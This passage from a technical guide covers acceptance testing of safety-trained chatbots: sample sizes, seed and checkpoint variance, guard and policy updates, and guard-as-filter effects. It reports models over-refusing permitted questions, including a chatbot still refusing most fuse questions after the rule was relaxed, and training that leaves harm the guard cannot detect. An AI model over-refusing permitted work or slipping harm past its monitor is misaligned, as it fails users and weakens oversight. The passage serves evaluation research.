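At least one reference judge for a policy-conditioned guard has to read the same written policy. Qwen3Guard has fixed categories, so it would never count a broken fuse-box rule as harm that the guard passed, and it might count answers that the shop allows. The annotators need the policy too. With agreement as low as 0.21, the shop should have them label a few dozen responses first and rewrite any rule they keep disagreeing on.

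## Accepting the trained model and handling later changes

An acceptance test decides whether one particular trained model is good enough to release. If the cheap checks come first, a bad model fails before anyone has spent time reading its answers:

1. Score its responses to harmful prompts with judges that did not supply the reward.
2. Count its refusals on benign and borderline prompts.
3. Test its general ability.
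4. Repeat these checks on several checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) and random seeds.
5. Have people read a sample of responses.

Two Llama runs from *Jev-as-a-Reward* show what the first three checks can catch. Both used WildGuard as the reward and differed only in random seed.

| Measure | Before training | Seed 42 | Seed 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench success | 28.7% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
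| StrongREJECT score (lower is safer) | 0.018 | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts | 8.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Refusals of OR-Bench's hard prompts | 28.7% | 59.1% | 19.6% |
| Win rate against the original model | 50% | 40.3% | 45.2% |

A team that used only HarmBench would accept both models, although both score slightly worse than the original on StrongREJECT's grader. The hardware shop would also need a judge that reads O1 to O3.

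XSTest gives the two models the same refusal rate, while OR-Bench's borderline prompts separate them by almost 40 points.

A comparison of open-ended answers is likely to reveal more about changes in general ability than a mathematics test. In *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and a policy-conditioned reward barely changed its score on a mathematics benchmark, from 53.4% to 52.4%. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered the score to 40.4%, so a team that uses both methods should still run the mathematics test.

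### How many prompts the refusal test needs

Suppose the shop will accept a model that refuses 5% of permitted questions but wants to reject one that refuses 8%. It allows a 5% chance of failing the good model and wants an 80% chance of catching the bad one. The number of prompts is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05\cdot0.95}+0.84\sqrt{0.08\cdot0.92}}{0.08-0.05}\right)^2\approx 382.$$

In practice the shop could use 400 prompts and reject any model that refuses 28 or more.

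Comparing two models takes more prompts, because both rates are uncertain. With a separate set of prompts for each model and a two-sided test, the shop needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\cdot0.95+0.08\cdot0.92)}{0.03^2}\approx 1{,}055$$

prompts per model. Giving both models the same prompts reduces this. If the new model refuses 4% of prompts that the old one answered, and answers 1% that the old one refused, about 430 prompts are enough.

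XSTest has 250 safe prompts. If two models were each tested on a separate set of that size, the comparison would detect a difference between refusal rates of 5% and 8% only about 28% of the time. OR-Bench's hard subset, with 1,319 prompts, is large enough for this comparison. Asking 100 prompts four times each gives less information than asking 400 different prompts once, because a model tends to refuse the same prompts every time.

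### Why one run proves little

With 1,319 prompts, the refusal rates of 59.1% and 19.6% are each accurate to within about three points, so the gap between them comes from training. A team that ran only one seed would conclude either that the WildGuard reward doubles over-refusal (seed 42) or that it cuts it by a third (seed 43).

Two runs are not enough to estimate the average either. The usual 95% interval for the mean of these two rates runs from 0% to 100%. Five runs with the same spread would still leave a margin of error of about 35 points.

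The shop can measure one model more accurately by testing it on more prompts, but it needs to train with more seeds to learn what the reward tends to produce. If the seed 43 model passed every other check, the shop could release it based on its own scores. But the shop could not assume that the next run with the same reward would turn out as well, which matters when a new written policy requires retraining.

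Results vary between seeds much more on some tasks than on others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a 7.7-point range in accuracy across three fine-tuning runs, larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe tested. In the same runs, the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports standard deviations of 5 to 12 points across three GRPO runs, and gives the mean instead of the best run. But in *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs scored within one point of each other at locating items on a screen. Refusal may resemble omitting the answer line, a behavior that a model either learns in a given run or doesn't, though nobody has shown this. Three seeds are a sensible minimum for comparing two rewards.

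Checkpoints vary too. The table shows HarmBench success in percent for three of the Jev runs.

| Run | Before | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability reward, Llama, seed 43 | 28.7 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| Delegation, Qwen2.5, seed 43 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 10.7 | 23.7 |
| Helpfulness added, Llama, seed 42 | 28.7 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 1.7 |

In the first two runs, the final model is much less safe than the step-200 model. In the third, the step-200 model has the best win rate against the original model (71.5%, compared with 59.4% for the final model), but its HarmBench attack success rate is over six times as high as the final model's. A team that requires a minimum level of safety would choose the final model from that run.

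Picking the best-scoring of several checkpoints makes that checkpoint look better than it is. If six checkpoints all truly refuse 5% of prompts, and each is measured on a separate set of 400 prompts, the lowest measured rate will average about 3.6%. The team should therefore choose a checkpoint using one set of prompts and run the acceptance test on another.

### What people should read

Automatic judges can make a good model look worse. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training to reduce refusals of benign requests and notes that a model more willing to engage can get lower automated safety scores. Reviewers read the cases behind the lower scores and found that nearly all were false positives or not egregious. Most of these cases involved sexual or hateful content in creative requests, such as historical fiction.

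With a simple random sample, readers would waste most of their time on refusals. In the Jev audit, refusals made up 94.5% of the late responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard labeled safe, so a random sample of 98 would have contained about five answers. The researchers instead sampled 83 answers and 15 refusals, then weighted the results to match the original proportions.

The shop could use a similar design for 200 responses, drawing most of them from answers near the limits of O1 to O3 and from cases where the judges disagree.

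### A new version of the guard

A guard update leaves the released model as it was, so the model needs no retraining. The update matters for the next training run. *Jev-as-a-Reward* gives a rule for this case, which the researchers applied when Jev moved from version 1.13 to 1.14:

- Repeat the offline checks, which cost only $0.14, on every human-labelled item. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset.
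- Keep the confidence threshold if confident verdicts still meet the original 95% rule. At the old threshold of 0.93, the new version reached 97.3%.
- Train with the new version and measure again how much harm it confidently passes.

High agreement between versions is not enough by itself. On the 1,609 responses from WildGuardTest, 98.2% agreement would mean 29 changed verdicts, about as many as Jev's 30 confident misses. If all the changes went in the same direction, they could nearly double the misses or nearly eliminate them. The new version had 29 confident misses, so this weakness hardly changed.

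The training evidence is less complete because the researchers didn't train any model against both versions. They used version 1.13 for all the Llama runs and version 1.14 for all the Qwen2.5 runs. Passed harm fell with both versions under the probability reward, but the results can't separate the effect of the update from that of the model.

Switching to a different guard requires repeating the whole procedure, including the human audit. Whenever the guard changes, a team can also rescore the responses saved from the last acceptance test and read those whose verdict changed. This may reveal violations that the last test missed in the model already in use.

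### A new written policy

A policy-conditioned guard applies a new policy as soon as the policy text in its prompt changes. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with stricter policies for its Safety Reasoner and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. These policy changes don't alter the weights of the model that writes the responses.

Suppose the hardware shop relaxes O2, which forbids instructions for work inside the main fuse box, to explicitly allow the chatbot to explain how to replace a blown fuse with one of the same rating. The guard, which the shop also uses to filter replies, passes the policy-swap test on this edit. But the chatbot was trained under the old rule, so it refuses 950 of the 1,000 customers who ask about a blown fuse (invented figures).

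| Outcome | Old O2 | New O2 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses | 950 | 950 |
| The chatbot answers and the guard blocks the reply | 45 | 1 |
| The customer gets an answer | 5 | 49 |

The guard now handles nearly every answer correctly, but 95% of customers still get a refusal that the policy no longer requires. The problem would not appear in the guard's logs, because a refusal doesn't break any rule.

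Starting strict therefore works better for a filter than for a reward. A team can loosen a filter in minutes, but a model that has learned from a strict reward to refuse too often needs more training to correct it.

Telling the model about the new rule may not help either. In CoSApien, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the public prosecutor's policy, which allows discussion of why offenders choose certain victims, along with five example answers. The model still refused to discuss why all the targets in a case might be male college students of colour.

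### Retraining, several policies or a filter

A filter can enforce a stricter rule immediately, but relaxing a rule requires changing the model, because a filter can't supply an answer that the model refuses to write. Zhang and colleagues measured this limit with a filter that used the same judge as the evaluation, so it made no mistakes by that judge's standard. The filter removed every unsafe answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the share of answers that were both helpful and safe stayed at 23.7%.

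The direct way to handle a policy change is to retrain with the new policy in the guard's prompt. A run at the scale of the Jev study takes about six hours on one H200 processor, followed by the acceptance test. If the released model refuses the newly permitted questions in every rollout, the reward has no answers to reinforce. The shop should then start from an earlier model or first fine-tune the released one on some examples of permitted answers.

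Wu and colleagues offer a faster way to train a policy into a model's weights, without a reward. A strong language model writes prompts that would break the policy. Two copies of the model being trained serve as teacher and student, and only the teacher has the policy in its prompt. The student writes a response, and training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The method keeps only the prompts on which the student most strongly prefers its own response to the teacher's. Training took 50 steps for general safety and 100 for medicine, law and finance.

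The next table compares this method with GRPO under a policy-conditioned reward. Qwen3Guard judged attack success, which is averaged over four sets of harmful prompts. Compliance is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model fully answered.

| Model | Attack success: before / GRPO / PolicyAlign | Compliance: before / GRPO / PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.3% / 5.6% / 4.7% | 92.0% / 79.4% / 90.0% |
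| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% / 7.5% / 7.0% | 94.4% / 82.0% / 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.9% / 3.5% / 3.0% | 96.4% / 86.2% / 90.4% |

GRPO lowered compliance by 10 to 13 points, and PolicyAlign lowered it by 2 to 6. GRPO was a baseline for a competing method, and better tuning or a helpfulness reward might have narrowed the gap.

These experiments tested new restrictions but did not test relaxed rules. PolicyAlign's prompts all break the policy, so they would not include the newly permitted questions about fuses. The teacher might also refuse those questions with the new policy in its prompt, as Llama did under the prosecutor's policy. The student could not then learn to answer them from the teacher. Wu and colleagues leave changes between policy versions to future work.

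A team that expects its policy to change often can train one model under many policies, so that the model follows whichever one is in its system prompt. Zhang and colleagues did this with 122,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Their scoring gave a large penalty for forbidden content, a medium one for not answering, and a small one for content that is risky but allowed. The table compares the trained model with the original, which had the same policies in its prompt.

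| | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Original, familiar policies | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Trained, familiar policies | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Original, new policies | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Trained, new policies | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training more than doubled the answers that were both helpful and safe, but unsafe answers rose by a similar factor. The model's safety also depends on who can edit its system prompt, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that the provider review each policy and never give end users direct control of it. A team could try the same idea in reinforcement learning by giving the model and the guard the same policy in their prompts and varying that policy across training prompts.

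*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a few special tokens for each safety rule. An operator adds the tokens to switch the rule on and leaves them out to switch it off. Leaving them out removes restrictions that exist only in the tokens, but not a refusal habit already in the weights.

### One guard as both reward and filter

A team that trains against a guard may also want to deploy it as a filter. Training removes mostly the harm that the guard can detect, so the same guard should catch a smaller share of what remains. Its recall on a public benchmark would then overstate how much protection it adds. This is an inference from the concentration that *Jev-as-a-Reward* measured during training, not from a test of a deployed filter.

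The WildGuard run with seed 42 shows how large the effect could be with a hypothetical strict filter that blocks every response WildGuard doesn't classify as safe with at least 99% confidence. The table covers responses to harmful prompts. The harmful rates by gpt-oss-120b's labels are calculated from its other two figures.

| Labels and period | Harmful responses | Share of them the filter would pass | Harm left after filtering |
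|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, first 50 steps | 8.8% | 3% | 0.27% |
| Qwen3Guard, second half | 0.4% | 55% | 0.21% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first 50 steps | about 9.8% | 10% | 0.95% |
| gpt-oss-120b, second half | about 3.0% | 66% | 2.01% |

Of the responses Qwen3Guard labeled harmful, the filter would have caught 97% early in training and 45% later, though the later figure is based on only about 60 responses. Using gpt-oss-120b's labels, more harm would get past the filter after training than before. An ordinary filter, which blocks only responses that are more likely harmful than safe, would miss at least as much.

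The effect was smaller with Jev's probability as the reward. In the run with the largest increase, the share of harm, as labeled by Qwen3Guard, that Jev confidently passed rose from 13% to 32%.

Nobody seems to have tested the same guard as both a training reward and an output filter. The closest published cases combine other roles. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) used one classifier both to block content and to measure the results, and its author warns that the measurements miss whatever the filter misses. Zhang and colleagues had a fine-tuned Llama model filter its own answers, which lowered its unsafe answers only from 17.9% to 16.1%. A direct test would train a model against one guard, then compare how well that guard and a second one filter the same responses from the model.

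A filter that uses the same guard as training should block fewer harmless replies than one that uses an unfamiliar guard, because the model has learned to avoid wording that the training guard flags. The filter may also catch the more obvious harm that a new jailbreak brings back.

A second guard from a different model family should add more protection, but both guards will miss some of the same harmful responses. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) found that stronger filtering reduced harmful output at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter tested. Before choosing a filter, the team should run each candidate on the harmful responses that people confirmed in the acceptance test, because those are the mistakes the trained model still makes.
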